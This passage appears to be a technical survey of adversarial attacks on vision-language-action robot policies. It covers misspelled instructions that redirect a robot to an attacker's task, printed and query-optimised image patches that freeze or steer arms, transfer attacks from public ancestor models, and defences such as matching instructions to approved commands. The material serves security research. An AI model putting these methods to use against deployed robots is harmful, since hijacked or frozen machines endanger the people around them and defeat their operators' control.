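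Feedback helps most in the attacks that require the least realistic access. To change whole images, an attacker has to get between the camera and the policy, and someone in that position could also replace the images. An attacker needs only a moment near the robot to place a printed patch, but feedback added just 4.4 points on average to patch attacks.

An attacker needs much less access to make a robot fail than to make it perform a chosen task. *TAPDreamer* (2026) describes an untargeted patch attack on world action models, which predict future states as well as actions. The attacker needs a public visual encoder and a few demonstration images from one task, but doesn't need to run the robot or obtain gradients from the rest of the policy. Forcing a fixed motor command can also require less access than forcing a whole task. In one version of the attack in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, the attacker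 sees only the policy's output actions.

Similar doubts about access apply to much research on attacking machine learning. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) surveyed 271 industrial practitioners and found that the usual attack scenarios occur in practice, but that researchers often assume the attacker has information that is rarely available. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues had already argued in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022) that actual attackers prefer simpler methods. Both papers predate most attacks on VLAs. Liu and colleagues also warn against treating the number of papers on an attack as a measure of how likely it is.

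Mass production could make TRACO's assumptions more realistic. If a company sold thousands of identical robots with the same policy, an attacker could buy one and run it in private as often as necessary. The attacker would still have to extract the policy's parameters, unless the company had used a public model unchanged. A patch that worked on the purchased robot might work on the others, provided their owners used similar words and kept similar objects on the table.

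## Redirecting a robot with small changes to the instruction

An attacker can also change the text of the instruction before an episode starts, without touching the camera, the scene or the model.

Small changes to the instruction can often make a robot fail, because many VLAs are sensitive even to harmless rewording. *Rephrase Before You Act* (Watts and Cui, 2026) found that $\pi_{0.5}$ turned on a simulated stove in every trial when told to "switch on the stove", but in only 2% of trials when the instruction called it a "hot plate". *CoBoVLA* (2026) reports that models with success rates of 97% to 99% on LIBERO-Goal drop to between 46% and 76% on LIBERO-Para, a benchmark of paraphrased instructions. Making the robot do a particular task is harder, because the altered text has to make the policy pursue that task from start to finish.

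Puthumanaillam and colleagues searched for such text. In their main example, the user asks the robot to put a bowl on the stove, and a slight misspelling makes it put the bowl on the plate instead, even though the altered instruction doesn't mention a plate.

### What counts as the user's command

Anyone who can edit the text could simply ask for the other task. A disguised edit is useful mainly when a person or a filter checks the instruction before the robot acts on it. Puthumanaillam and colleagues therefore require the altered text to pass four checks:

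- It differs from the original by at most 12 character edits.
- It is a readable instruction, with no invisible characters or junk words.
- It contains no words for the attacker's task, including synonyms and near misspellings, and no phrases that cancel or correct the command. An instruction not to use the plate fails this check because it names the plate.
- It still expresses the user's command. After spelling correction, a parser must find the same action, object, relation and destination. The closest match in a list of approved commands must be the user's command, and a language model must agree that the task is the same.

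Twelve edits is a loose limit for "put the bowl on the stove", which has only 25 characters, so the other checks matter more. Successful attacks typically needed 2.4 to 5.4 edits, depending on the model. Software applied all four checks during the search, and people did not approve each instruction, though the researchers tuned the language model's part in the checks against human judgements.

The run must also end with the attacker's task done and the user's task not done. The attack therefore counts as a failure if the robot drops the bowl on the floor or completes both tasks.

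### The search and the access it needs

Like TRACO, the search uses the policy itself as a guide. For each recorded image, the attacker obtains the policy's action under the user's instruction, under the attacker's instruction and under a candidate text. Let $d_A$ be the squared distance from the candidate's action to the attacker's and $d_U$ the squared distance to the user's, both divided by the squared distance between those two actions. The main part of the candidate's score is the loss

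$$\max(0,\ d_A - d_U + 0.05).$$

If the candidate's action lies a quarter of the way from the attacker's action to the user's, $d_A$ is 1/16, $d_U$ is 9/16 and the loss is zero. The loss is 0.05 halfway between the two actions and 1.05 at the user's action.

The attacker runs the robot with the most promising candidate instructions, adds the images from those runs to the collection, and scores new candidates on the whole collection. On LIBERO-Goal with $\pi_{0.5}$, the full search found a working instruction in 95.1% of episodes, compared with 79.3% without the added images and 11.7% with random edits.

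Ye and colleagues found that keeping images from earlier rounds made their attack worse. The difference may be that they fitted a single pattern to all the images, whereas here the images only help rank candidates, and a real run shows which one works.

This is a query attack. Gradients can suggest edits but aren't necessary, whereas the image attacks by Ye and colleagues depend on them. The attacker must be able to run the victim's policy in the task environment, give it any text, read its actions and restart the episode many times. The default settings allow up to 128 trial runs of candidate instructions per episode. Puthumanaillam and colleagues acknowledge that this setup may overstate what an attacker could do to a robot with restricted access.

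Their figure of 41.6 queries per success for $\pi_{0.5}$ on LIBERO-Goal understates how many queries the search needs. By their definition, the count includes two runs to check that both tasks are feasible and one to verify the result. The policy makes a decision every five actions and, in the tests for *SABER*, averaged about 105 actions per run on this suite without an attack. Three runs of that length would need about 63 queries, before the attacker scored any candidates.

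### Success rates on nine models

The table gives results in percent, averaged over the four LIBERO suites. The third column shows how often each policy completed the attacker's task when directly instructed to do it. The last column is that rate multiplied by the redirection rate.

| Model | User's task, normal instruction | Attacker's task, asked directly | Redirected, of attackable episodes | Redirected, of all episodes (at most) |
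|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 69.4 | 91.8 | 64 |
| MolmoAct | 86.6 | 82.1 | 93.4 | 77 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 94.2 | 91.7 | 97.5 | 89 |
| Octo | 75.1 | 70.8 | 88.6 | 63 |
| SmolVLA | 88.8 | 85.4 | 94.7 | 81 |
| GR00T-N1 | 93.9 | 92.6 | 96.8 | 90 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 94.8 | 93.9 | 89 |
| $\pi_0$-FAST | 85.5 | 82.9 | 95.6 | 79 |
| VLA-0 | 94.7 | 91.9 | 82.8 | 76 |

The redirection rates range from 82.8% to 97.5%, with seven models above 90%. They cover only "attackable" episodes, in which the policy completes the user's task under the normal instruction and the attacker's task when instructed to do it directly. OpenVLA could do the attacker's task in 69.4% of episodes and had a redirection rate of 91.8%, so the attack redirected it in at most $0.694 \times 0.918 \approx 64\%$ of all episodes. The share is lower if OpenVLA failed the user's task in some of the episodes where it could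 do the attacker's.

Leaving out tasks that a policy can't do is reasonable, since no instruction could redirect it to them, but it hides a difference between models. When all episodes are counted, more capable policies are generally easier to redirect because they can do more of the tasks an attacker might choose.

These figures are also much higher than those for TRAP and TRACO, partly because the tests differ. Here, the attacker searches for text that works in one specific episode. The objects start in the same places in the search and the final test, and policies that use random noise run with a fixed seed. The final test is a single run. The patches, however, had to work on new arrangements of the objects. An attacker who had to choose the text before knowing the bowl's starting position would probably do worse than the table suggests.

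In the episodes tested, though, almost every failure was also a success for the attacker. OpenVLA failed the user's task in 94.6% of attackable episodes and met the full condition for redirection in 91.8%. The two rates are close partly because the search continues until an instruction produces the attacker's task or the budget runs out.

### Tests on a physical arm

Puthumanaillam and colleagues also attacked $\pi_{0.5}$, SmolVLA and GR00T-N1 on an SO-100, a small tabletop arm. They trained each model on 20 tasks, with 50 demonstrations per task. They ran the search for altered instructions on the physical arm and reset the objects by hand between runs. An operator stood ready to stop the arm.

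For the final test, they ran 15 trials per instruction and task, shifting the objects by up to about 3 cm and turning them by up to about 15 degrees. This tested whether one altered instruction works in slightly different layouts, which the simulated trials did not. The policies did the user's task reliably under the normal instruction, but their success rate dropped sharply under the altered one. That drop alone does not show that the robot did what the attacker wanted, so people who had not seen the search history also judged from camera recordings whether each object ended up in the attacker's chosen place. The researchers conclude that redirection also works on real robots.

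These policies were trained on only one wording per task, which may have made them unusually sensitive to small edits. Training on more varied wording helps but may not be enough. Watts and Cui studied a version of $\pi_0$ trained on rephrased instructions, and single edits still changed its success rate by up to 61 percentage points.

### Tracing the effect to the destination

To find out which part of the instruction redirects the robot, Puthumanaillam and colleagues gave $\pi_{0.5}$ the altered text and replaced its internal vectors with those from the normal instruction, one piece of text and one layer at a time. If a replacement makes the action less like the one for the attacker's task, the vector it replaced contributed to the attack.

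The misspelled word for the destination caused the effect. The model splits this word into several unfamiliar pieces, and restoring the vectors for those pieces removed the attacker-like behaviour from the first few actions. Restoring the vectors for "put" or "bowl" changed little.

This test used a single camera image, so it covers only the start of the redirection. The researchers also followed an attacked run and compared the policy's actions with its actions under each of the two unaltered instructions. At most decisions, the actions were closer to those for the attacker's task, especially where the two tasks required clearly different movements.

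Neither experiment explains why misspelling "stove" leads the robot to the plate in particular. Perhaps most misspellings don't, and the search finds the few that do. The low success rate of random edits fits this explanation.

### Cleaning up the instruction before the policy receives it

A defender can process the text before it reaches the policy. Puthumanaillam and colleagues tested five such defences with $\pi_{0.5}$ on LIBERO-Goal, and let the attacker search again with each one in place. "Normal performance kept" is the share of its usual success that the policy keeps with the defence in place and no attack.

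| Processing | Attack success (%) | Normal performance kept (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1 | 100.0 |
| Standardising special characters | 92.4 | 99.7 |
| Standardising spaces | 83.7 | 99.4 |
| Removing punctuation | 58.3 | 98.6 |
| Correcting spelling | 31.8 | 96.9 |
| Replacing the text with the nearest approved command | 7.4 | 94.2 |

Light formatting changes don't stop most attacks because they don't repair ordinary misspellings. Spelling correction stops many more, but it can miss a word with a symbol in the middle. Removing punctuation before correcting the spelling might stop more attacks, but the researchers tested each kind of processing separately.

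The strongest defence compares the text with a list of approved commands and sends the closest one to the policy. It cut attack success from 95.1% to 7.4%. However, the test favours this defence, because the attacker may only use text whose closest match, by the same measure, is the user's command. The defence should therefore turn every permitted instruction back into the user's command, so it's unclear why any attacks still succeeded. An attacker without that constraint could look for text that a person reads as the user's command but the software matches to a different one.

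### The cost to open-ended instructions

Replacing the text limits the robot to the commands on the list. The software always chooses the closest one, however poor the match. In an example from Puthumanaillam and colleagues, a user asks the robot to move a mug next to a plate. If the list has no command for "next to", the robot may put the mug on the plate instead, doing the wrong task even without an attacker.

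The 94.2% figure does not reflect this drawback because it comes from the benchmark's own ten tasks. A fixed list might suit a factory robot with ten jobs, but in a home it would remove much of the reason for using a VLA. The robot could ask the user to confirm whenever the match is poor, but it would then interrupt people most often when they make unusual requests.

Watts and Cui standardise wording without a fixed list. They ran policies on many phrasings of a few tasks and had a language model turn the results into 10 to 20 rules, such as keeping the word "plate" instead of "dish". Before each episode, another language model rewrites the instruction once to follow these rules. This raised the success rate of $\pi_0$ on 12 new tasks by 16% to 27% in relative terms, though the baselines were low, between 23% and 26%. On LIBERO tasks from its training set, the success rate of $\pi_{0.5}$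 rose from 93.6% to 97.8%.

A rewriter like this would probably fix many misspellings too. But the "adversarial" instructions in that study were convoluted and had not been optimised against the policy, so the results provide little evidence of how well the method would work against instructions found by a deliberate search.

*CoBoVLA* modifies the policy by placing a set of discrete codes between the language and the actions. Its success rate fell by 10.3 points between LIBERO-Goal and its paraphrased version, compared with 26.2 for $\pi_{0.5}$ in earlier work. The two figures come from slightly different test procedures, and resistance to paraphrases may not extend to text chosen by an attacker.

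### SABER: failure, delay and broken limits

*SABER* trains a small language model to edit a robot's instructions, using tools that change characters, replace words and add clauses. The model learns through reinforcement learning to make the robot fail its task, take needlessly long or break more constraints, but not to make it perform a task the attacker chose.

The training uses only the outcomes of runs on $\pi_{0.5}$, not the policy's gradients. The researchers then tested the trained attacker on new tasks with $\pi_{0.5}$ and five other VLAs, so most of the results measure transfer. The attacker could make up to 200 character edits. On average, it used about 13 when aiming for failure, 122 when aiming for longer runs and 64 when aiming for violations.

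Average task success across the six policies fell from 93.9% to 73.3%. Attackers trained to lengthen runs made them 55% longer, and those trained to cause violations increased them by 33%. Success dropped by 48.9 points on LIBERO-Goal, 15.5 on Long and 8.9 on both Spatial and Object. Violations rose to 2.6 times the normal number on Goal but hardly changed on Spatial or Object.

All the tasks in LIBERO-Goal share one scene, so a policy has to use the instruction there, but elsewhere it may partly ignore the text. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) reports that earlier studies disagree about how much policies depend on the instruction. One found that fine-tuned VLAs mostly ignore instructions, while another found that their performance collapses after minimal rewording.

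The results for $\pi_{0.5}$ show how differently the two instruction attacks performed:

| Suite | Redirected by Puthumanaillam and colleagues (% of attackable episodes) | Success lost under *SABER* (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 98.4 | 6.7 |
| Object | 98.8 | 0.0 |
| Goal | 97.9 | 46.7 |
| Long | 94.9 | 13.3 |

On Object, *SABER* had no effect, although its goal was easier and it could make far more edits. One reason is that its trained attacker writes text for a task it has not practised on, whereas Puthumanaillam and colleagues try many texts in the episode they attack. *SABER* also used only 15 episodes per suite and model, so a loss of 6.7 points is a single episode. Even so, a policy that partly ignores the text on Object should be hard to redirect with two or three edits, and the 98.8% result there is worth replicating.

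*SABER* also does not require the altered text to keep the user's meaning. Its tools can swap an object's attributes or add new goals. If an edit changes which object the instruction names, a robot that fetches the new object is following the altered instruction, but the study counts this as a failure.

### VLA-Fool: text, images and mismatches

In *When Alignment Fails*, Yan, Xie and colleagues (2025) combined attacks on text, images and the match between them in a set called VLA-Fool. They tested it on one fine-tuned OpenVLA model in LIBERO and measured failure rates. All the attacks are untargeted. The table shows a selection of the failure rates, averaged over LIBERO's four task suites.

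| Attack | Access | Failure rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Words chosen with gradients | White-box | 79.2 |
| The same, but limited to vaguer references to objects | White-box | 74.1 |
| Random code added after the instruction | Black-box | 82.3 |
| Misleading text added before the instruction | Black-box | 40.5 |
| Patch on the robot's arm | White-box | 100.0 |
| Random black and white pixels | Black-box | 84.9 |

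The table doesn't give failure rates without an attack. Wang and colleagues report that OpenVLA fails 23.5% of the time on average without one, and 46.3% of the time on Long, where two of the VLA-Fool attacks produced lower failure rates. Gradients seem to add little for text, since random code caused slightly more failures than optimised words. Some of the text attacks tell the robot to do something else or add a "not" to the command, so here too a failure may be a correct response to a different instruction.

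The mismatch attack disturbs the policy's links between words and parts of the image. Let $p_i$ be the vector for the $i$-th of $N$ image regions and $w_j$ the vector for the $j$-th of $M$ pieces of text, with $p'_i$ and $w'_j$ for the altered inputs. The attack maximises

$$\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big|\cos(p_i,w_j)-\cos(p'_i,w'_j)\big| .$$

If the attack lowers the similarity between the word "bowl" and the region that shows the bowl from 0.8 to 0.1, that pair contributes 0.7 to the sum. The objective increases with any change in these similarities, even one that leaves the word linked to nothing useful, so it gives the attacker no control over what the robot does next.

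Yan and colleagues report average failure rates of 95.6% to 100% for this attack. They list the results by pairs of different LIBERO suites, which suggests they combined instructions from one suite with scenes from another. If so, the robot may often have had no way to follow the instruction.

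## Attacks that see only the robot's output actions

An attacker who alters the robot's instructions can test a few promising edits and keep the best. But a patch contains thousands of colour values, far too many to test every combination. An attacker without access to the policy's gradients can estimate them from the actions it outputs.

### Estimating a direction from random variations

The attacker makes several randomly altered copies of the current perturbation, sends each to the policy and measures how far the resulting action is from the target action. The attacker then combines all the alterations into one update, which moves the perturbation towards those that did better than average and away from those that did worse.

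This example reuses the toy policy $a = 2x_1 - x_2 + 0.5x_3$, with a clean action of 0.6 and a target of 0.62. This time the attacker doesn't know the weights and sees only $a$. Each of the three variations below raises or lowers every input by 0.005.

| Variation | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Action | Distance from target | Difference from average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | + | + | 0.6075 | 0.0125 | −0.0067 |
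| 2 | + | − | − | 0.6125 | 0.0075 | −0.0117 |
| 3 | − | + | − | 0.5825 | 0.0375 | +0.0183 |

For each input, the attacker multiplies the signs by the last column and adds the results. This gives −0.0367 for $x_1$, 0.0233 for $x_2$ and −0.0133 for $x_3$. The distance grows in the direction of these numbers, so the attacker goes the opposite way, raising $x_1$, lowering $x_2$ and raising $x_3$. This is the right direction, although none of the three variations had this combination of signs. Changing the inputs by 0.0071, −0.0045 and 0.0026 produces an action of 0.62.

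Too few samples can mislead the attacker. With only the first two variations, the same calculation leaves $x_1$ unchanged, although $x_1$ matters most, and lowers $x_3$ when it should raise it.

In general, with $K$ random variations $\epsilon_k$, a loss $L_k$ for each and a reference value $b$ such as the average loss, the estimate is proportional to

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(L_k - b)\,\epsilon_k .$$

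The attack with the patterned ball used a similar estimate, but each sample required a whole run of the robot. This attack needs only the policy's response to a recorded image for each sample, so the robot doesn't have to move.

These methods come from attacks on image classifiers. *ZOO* (2017) estimated gradients from queries without training a substitute model. Tu, Ting and colleagues (2018) point out in *AutoZOOM* that ZOO changes one input value at a time. With two queries per value, a full gradient for an image with about 270,000 values would take over half a million queries.

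In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018), Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues changed all the values at once, using pairs of opposite random variations. They made a classifier output a chosen wrong label for 99.2% of 1,000 images, with a median of 11,550 queries. Tu and colleagues searched fewer values by varying a compressed version of the perturbation and using a decoder to expand it to full size. This cut the average number of queries by at least 93% compared with *ZOO*.

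### A natural-looking patch from a diffusion model

*Hidden in Plain Sight*, released in August 2026, applies both ideas to robots in an attack called DURA. The attacker wants a patch that looks like an ordinary picture but makes a VLA output one fixed action, such as staying still or moving forward. The attacker looks for this patch using a diffusion model that generates images by gradually removing noise from a compressed representation.

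1. The attacker compresses an ordinary picture and adds noise until much of its detail is gone.
2. The attacker mixes in some of the representation that the diffusion model would have reached by this stage without an attack, then has the model remove a little noise. This keeps the result close to a natural picture.
3. The attacker shifts the representation slightly in a direction that should bring the policy's action closer to the target.
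4. After repeating steps 2 and 3 until the noise is gone, the attacker decodes the result into a patch.

With $z$ for the current representation and $z_{\mathrm{clean}}$ for the one without an attack, steps 2 and 3 are

$$u = \mathrm{denoise}\big(0.8\,z + 0.2\,z_{\mathrm{clean}}\big), \qquad z_{\mathrm{next}} = u - s\,g ,$$

where $s$ is the step size and $g$ the attack direction. The procedure is the same for both kinds of access except for how the attacker obtains $g$.

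An attacker who can compute gradients decodes $u$ into a patch, inserts it into a batch of recorded images and computes how the loss changes with each number in $u$. An attacker who sees only the policy's actions instead decodes 2,048 noisy variations of $u$ into patches, inserts them into the same images and compares the resulting actions with the target. The formula for $\hat g$ then uses these comparisons to estimate the gradient, up to a scale factor that depends on the amount of noise.

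The loss also has to change. An attacker with gradients can make the target's action tokens more likely, as in the targeted objective by Wang and colleagues. Queries don't reveal token probabilities, so an attacker who relies on them uses the squared distance between the predicted and target movements. This loss falls as the predicted movement gets closer to the target, even if the two never match.

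### About 200,000 queries per patch

The researchers updated each patch 100 times, so at 2,048 queries per update, each patch takes 204,800 queries. The policy may have to predict many more actions than that, because the attacker tests every candidate patch on a batch of images. If a query means one candidate patch and the batch has 16 images, as in the researchers' timing test, the policy makes about 3.3 million predictions.

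According to *OpenVLA*, the model outputs about six actions per second on one RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. At that speed, 204,800 predictions would take about nine and a half hours, and 3.3 million would take over six days. Faster hardware and parallel processing would shorten these times. With gradients, DURA reached a high failure rate within minutes on one H200, a data-centre processor, while attacks that optimise pixels directly took hours. DURA's query version takes longer than its gradient version.

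DURA can also work with fewer queries. In one test on OpenVLA, the failure rate under DURA rose from 49% with 128 queries per update to 100% with 2,048, and was already high with 512. Under the query-based baseline, TMA-NES, it stayed between 40% and 48% across the same range. TMA-NES combines Wang and colleagues' targeted objective with Ilyas and colleagues' gradient estimate and varies the pixels directly. DURA makes more progress with the same number of queries, probably because it searches a smaller space.

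The attacker still needs an interface that accepts any image and instruction and returns the policy's action. A company that hides its model's parameters may not offer one, and if it does, it could notice hundreds of thousands of similar requests.

### Failure rates on OpenVLA

The table gives the study's "attack success rates", which are failure rates, in percent. The suite results are for patches made from simulated data. The last column gives the mean LIBERO result for patches made with real-world data and the general OpenVLA model.

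| Patch | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Mean | Mean, real-world data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3 | 11.6 | 20.8 | 46.3 | 23.5 | 23.5 |
| Ordinary picture | 27.0 | 38.0 | 26.0 | 67.0 | 39.5 | 39.5 |
| TMA-NES, queries | 43.0 | 36.0 | 30.0 | 60.0 | 42.3 | 39.3 |
| DURA, queries | 100.0 | 96.0 | 68.0 | 80.0 | 86.0 | 79.3 |
| DURA, gradients | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

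An ordinary picture in the scene already raises the failure rate by 16 points. The query baseline's mean failure rate is less than three points above the ordinary picture's with simulated data and no higher with real-world data, so its optimisation seems to have achieved almost nothing. DURA's lead of about 40 points over this baseline is therefore nearly the same as its lead over an ordinary picture.

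DURA causes failures without using gradients. The robot completes 60.5% of its tasks with an ordinary picture in view, but 14.0% with a DURA patch made from queries and simulated data, a relative loss of 77%. The patches made with real-world data have to transfer from the general model to its fine-tuned versions, so their 79.3% depends on how well they transfer as well as on the queries.

The patches score as more natural than earlier ones on six automatic measures of image quality, but those scores do not show whether a person in the room would notice a patch.

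### How often the policy output the target action

The next table compares the failure rates on OpenVLA with "attack precision", the share of steps that match the target. The precision figures come from 100 trials per suite.

| Condition | Failure rate (%) | Steps matching the target (%) | Range across suites (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 23.5 | 25.0 | 19–32 |
| DURA, queries | 86.0 | 67.3 | 48–84 |
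| DURA, gradients | 100.0 | 82.0 | 61–99 |

The patch made with gradients caused failure in every trial and made the robot output the target action in just over four steps out of five. The patch made with queries did so in about two steps out of three. The robot outputs the target action in 25% of steps even without the attack, so the query attack changed a little over half of the steps that would not otherwise have matched.

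Even this may overstate the attacker's control. The researchers describe the result as freezing, so the target was apparently to stay still. Suppose the arm is still for 25 of the 100 steps in a normal run. If a confusing image makes the robot miss its object and then get stuck until a time limit at step 300, the arm is still for 225 of the 300 steps. The precision is then 75%, although nothing pushed the policy towards staying still.

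The researchers conclude that the optimised pattern, not merely the presence of a patch, causes the freezing. But they compare the optimised patch with no patch. To support their conclusion, they would need the same figure for the ordinary picture.

### A second model and a real arm

On $\pi_0$-FAST, DURA caused failure in every trial on all four suites, whether it used gradients or queries. The failure rate was 14.5% without a patch, 20.8% with an ordinary picture and 31.3% with the query baseline. The query attack was less effective on OpenVLA, which still completed 14% of tasks. By contrast, FreezeVLA, which makes faint changes to whole images, froze OpenVLA far more often than the model it calls $\pi_0$. The two studies measure different things, but they give little reason to call either model generally more resistant.

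For the physical test, the researchers told a Franka arm to put a slice of bread into a basket and held a printed patch in view of its single camera. The arm stopped and stayed still until they removed the patch, then continued with the task. When they put the patch back, it stopped again. They also report making the arm wrongly move forward.

The robot stopped twice in one run, which is good evidence that something about the patch caused the stops. Holding up an ordinary picture of the same size would have shown whether the optimised pattern mattered. The researchers don't report the number of trials or the success rate for this test, or whether they made the patch with gradients or queries.

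### Queries while the robot is running

DURA's attacker makes all the queries in advance and doesn't change the patch afterwards. *BadWAM* (Li, Yang and Wang, 2026) instead computes a new perturbation for the whole camera image each time the policy makes a decision. It attacks world action models, moving the action as far as possible from its normal value to cause any kind of failure.

The attacker queries the model 17 times per decision, once for the normal action and twice for each of eight pairs of opposite variations. This cut the robot's success rate on LIBERO from 96.5% to 43.1% for a model that outputs only actions. The table gives success rates in percent for two models that also predict future images.

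| Model | No attack | Random noise | Query attack | Gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts future and actions together | 98.1 | 71.0 | 61.5 | 49.2 |
| Predicts the future first | 98.4 | 75.2 | 66.1 | 52.8 |

On both models, random noise of the same strength caused a drop nearly three-quarters as large as the query attack did. The gradient attack did more damage, although it used only one perturbation per episode.

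An untargeted attacker can work with only 17 queries because almost any large change in the action helps. But the robot has to wait while the attacker makes these queries. A version with 32 variations took about 30 seconds per decision, so the standard version with 16 would take roughly 15 seconds. Anyone watching a real robot would notice such pauses. Li and colleagues ran the attack only in simulation, and say they did not optimise their code for speed.

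### From one action to a chosen task

Even if DURA's patch produced its target action at every step, the arm would only stay still or keep moving forward, but a task needs different actions at different moments. Ye and colleagues note that a prescribed action determines how the robot deviates but not which task it completes.

A lack of gradients is not the main obstacle. Puthumanaillam and colleagues also relied on the policy's outputs to search for altered instructions, but their target action differed for every image, while DURA uses the same target for all images.

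Yin, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Test-time Adversarial Takeover*, show that an attacker can steer a robot to a chosen result by switching between patches that each cause a fixed action. With full access to several diffusion policies, they made four patches for each policy, one for each direction of movement in a plane. A person watched the robot and pressed keys to switch patches, which software inserted into the camera images. Four researchers took turns as the attacker on three simulated tasks and one with a real wheeled robot. The robot reached the attacker's target in all 40 trials of each task.

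In simulated indoor navigation, individual patches shifted the policy's action in the intended direction for only 66% to 70% of test images. When the researchers kept one patch in place for 150 steps in a block-pushing task, the robot drifted further and further off course. The person provided the feedback that a fixed patch lacks, correcting such errors by choosing the next patch.

With DURA's printed patch, the researchers could turn one command to the Franka arm on and off. To steer an arm through a whole task this way, an attacker would need more patches for other directions and for the gripper, and a way to swap them while watching the robot. Yin and colleagues tested only movement in a plane, which required no grasping.

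## Attacks built on public models without access to the robot

A transfer attack needs no responses from the victim's policy, whereas DURA needs about 200,000 to make one patch. Attackers can easily find a model to build a transfer attack on, since developers usually make a VLA by fine-tuning a public vision-language model (its ancestor).

Pang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*, argue that a VLA inherits from its ancestor VLM the ability to recognise what is in a scene and find the parts that matter for an instruction. Robot datasets are much smaller and narrower than the VLM's training data, so fine-tuning on them probably leaves much of the VLM's internal representation of images intact. A patch that disrupts this representation in the VLM may therefore disrupt it in the robot too.

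### When a perturbation carries over

A perturbation transfers if the direction that raises the loss on the attacker's model also raises it on the victim model. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) explains that this requires the two models' gradients to point in similar directions.

Suppose the public model is the toy policy $a = 2x_1 - x_2 + 0.5x_3$, and fine-tuning has turned it into $1.5x_1 - 0.8x_2 - 0.2x_3$. An attacker who knows only the public model raises $x_1$, lowers $x_2$ and raises $x_3$, each by 0.01. This raises the fine-tuned policy's action by 0.021, close to the 0.025 possible with full access. The same perturbation raises the action of an unrelated policy with weights of −0.5, 1 and 2 by only 0.005, out of a possible 0.035.

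Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, measured how similar two VLAs' internal vectors for the same images are. A single linear map from one model's vectors to the other's explained about 65% of the variation. If a patch changes the first model's vectors by $\Delta z$ and the second's by $\Delta g$, they prove that

$$\|\Delta g\|_2 \ \ge\ \sigma\,\|\Delta z\|_2 - \varepsilon_E ,$$

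where $\sigma$ is the smallest factor by which the map scales any vector, and $\varepsilon_E$ limits the error from whatever the map leaves out. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon_E = 1$, a change of 10 in the first model guarantees a change of at least 4 in the second.

But the two models seem to share only some directions, and the map may shrink others almost to zero. If it does, $\sigma$ is close to zero and the bound guarantees nothing. The bound also doesn't predict what the robot will do once its vectors have changed.

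### EDPA: breaking the match between image and text

*Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) attacks only the encoders, which turn the image and the instruction into vectors. Its patch attack, EDPA, has two objectives. The first changes the similarity between each image region and each word, much as VLA-Fool's mismatch attack does, but without altering the text. The second, which has four times the weight, makes each region's vector more similar to other regions' vectors than to its own normal value.

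In the main experiments, the attacker has the victim model's encoder. Another experiment tests whether patches made on a base model transfer to a victim model fine-tuned from it. The table gives failure rates in percent, averaged over the four LIBERO suites.

| Victim | No patch | Random noise | EDPA, base model | EDPA, victim's own encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 25.3 | 46.7 | 75.1 | 100.0 |
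| OpenVLA-OFT | 2.8 | 14.3 | 29.8 | 64.8 |
| $\pi_0$ | 14.7 | 19.4 | 23.9 | 46.1 |

The attack is much weaker without the victim's own encoder. On OpenVLA, the transferred patch still raises the failure rate 28 percentage points above that for random noise, but on $\pi_0$ the difference is under five points. OpenVLA-OFT and $\pi_0$ also have a wrist camera, and the researchers inserted a separate patch into each camera's image, which a single sticker on a table could not do.

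Many of the patches again resembled robot arms. Xu and colleagues suspect that the encoder has become too sensitive to robot arms, which appear in nearly every training image. They also retrain the encoder as a defence.

### UPA-RFAS: features and attention

Lu and colleagues make their patch, UPA-RFAS, on one VLA and use it on others. The main objective pushes the model's image vectors away from their normal values. Before each update to the patch, an inner step adds faint noise to the image to weaken the patch's effect, so the patch has to work despite it. There are two further objectives. One directs the attention of important words in the instruction to the patch, and the other makes the patch's vector resemble those of phrases such as "pick up" or "left" instead of that of the instruction.

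A patch made on OpenVLA reduced the success rate of an OpenVLA-OFT model trained on all four suites from 98.25% to 5.75%. The best earlier patch by Wang and colleagues reduced it to 41.25%. With real-world images and the general OpenVLA model, the new patch reduced success to 40.25%, while the best earlier patch reduced it to 65%.

The transfer tests did not include a random patch for comparison. In the EDPA study, random-noise patches lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate by about 12 points, so the effect of a random patch can explain only a small part of a 92-point drop. Random noise lowered $\pi_0$'s success rate by about five points, so the same effect could explain most of its fall from 92% to 86% under the patch made from simulated images.

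Most of the transfer seems to come from the objective on image vectors. In one test on OpenVLA-OFT, the success rate was 61.5% under the full attack and 85.75% when that objective was removed. Removing the attention objective instead gave 62.5%, and removing the objective on phrases gave 63.5%. These last two differ too little from the full attack to mean much with 400 trials.

### VLA-Hijack: a false robot arm

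In *VLA-Hijack*, Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) start from the observation that adversarial patches often resemble robot arms. They argue that a VLA has to locate its own arm in the image before it can plan a movement, and that an attacker can exploit this by showing it a false arm.

The patch makes the image vectors less like their normal values, especially where the model's attention is highest, which often includes the real arm. It also makes the patch's own vectors resemble those of an arm. To do this, the attack alternates between matching them to words such as "robot" and "claw" and matching them to the average vector of a real arm cut out of a camera image.

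The researchers made a patch using the OpenVLA model trained for the Spatial suite and tested it on 11 other models. Of the three model families, only CronusVLA uses several successive images. The table gives average failure rates in percent.

| Victims | No patch | Random noise | Picture of an arm | UADA | VLA-Hijack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA (3 models) | 28.7 | 33.5 | 44.7 | 96.2 | 99.9 |
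| UniVLA (4 models) | 5.1 | 6.9 | 10.3 | 18.4 | 73.6 |
| CronusVLA (4 models) | 8.3 | 9.6 | 10.0 | 12.7 | 21.1 |

Averaged over all 11 models, VLA-Hijack caused failure in 61.64% of trials, compared with 15.11% for random noise. Results varied widely between models. The attack worked on nearly every OpenVLA trial but raised the failure rate on CronusVLA by only about 13 points.

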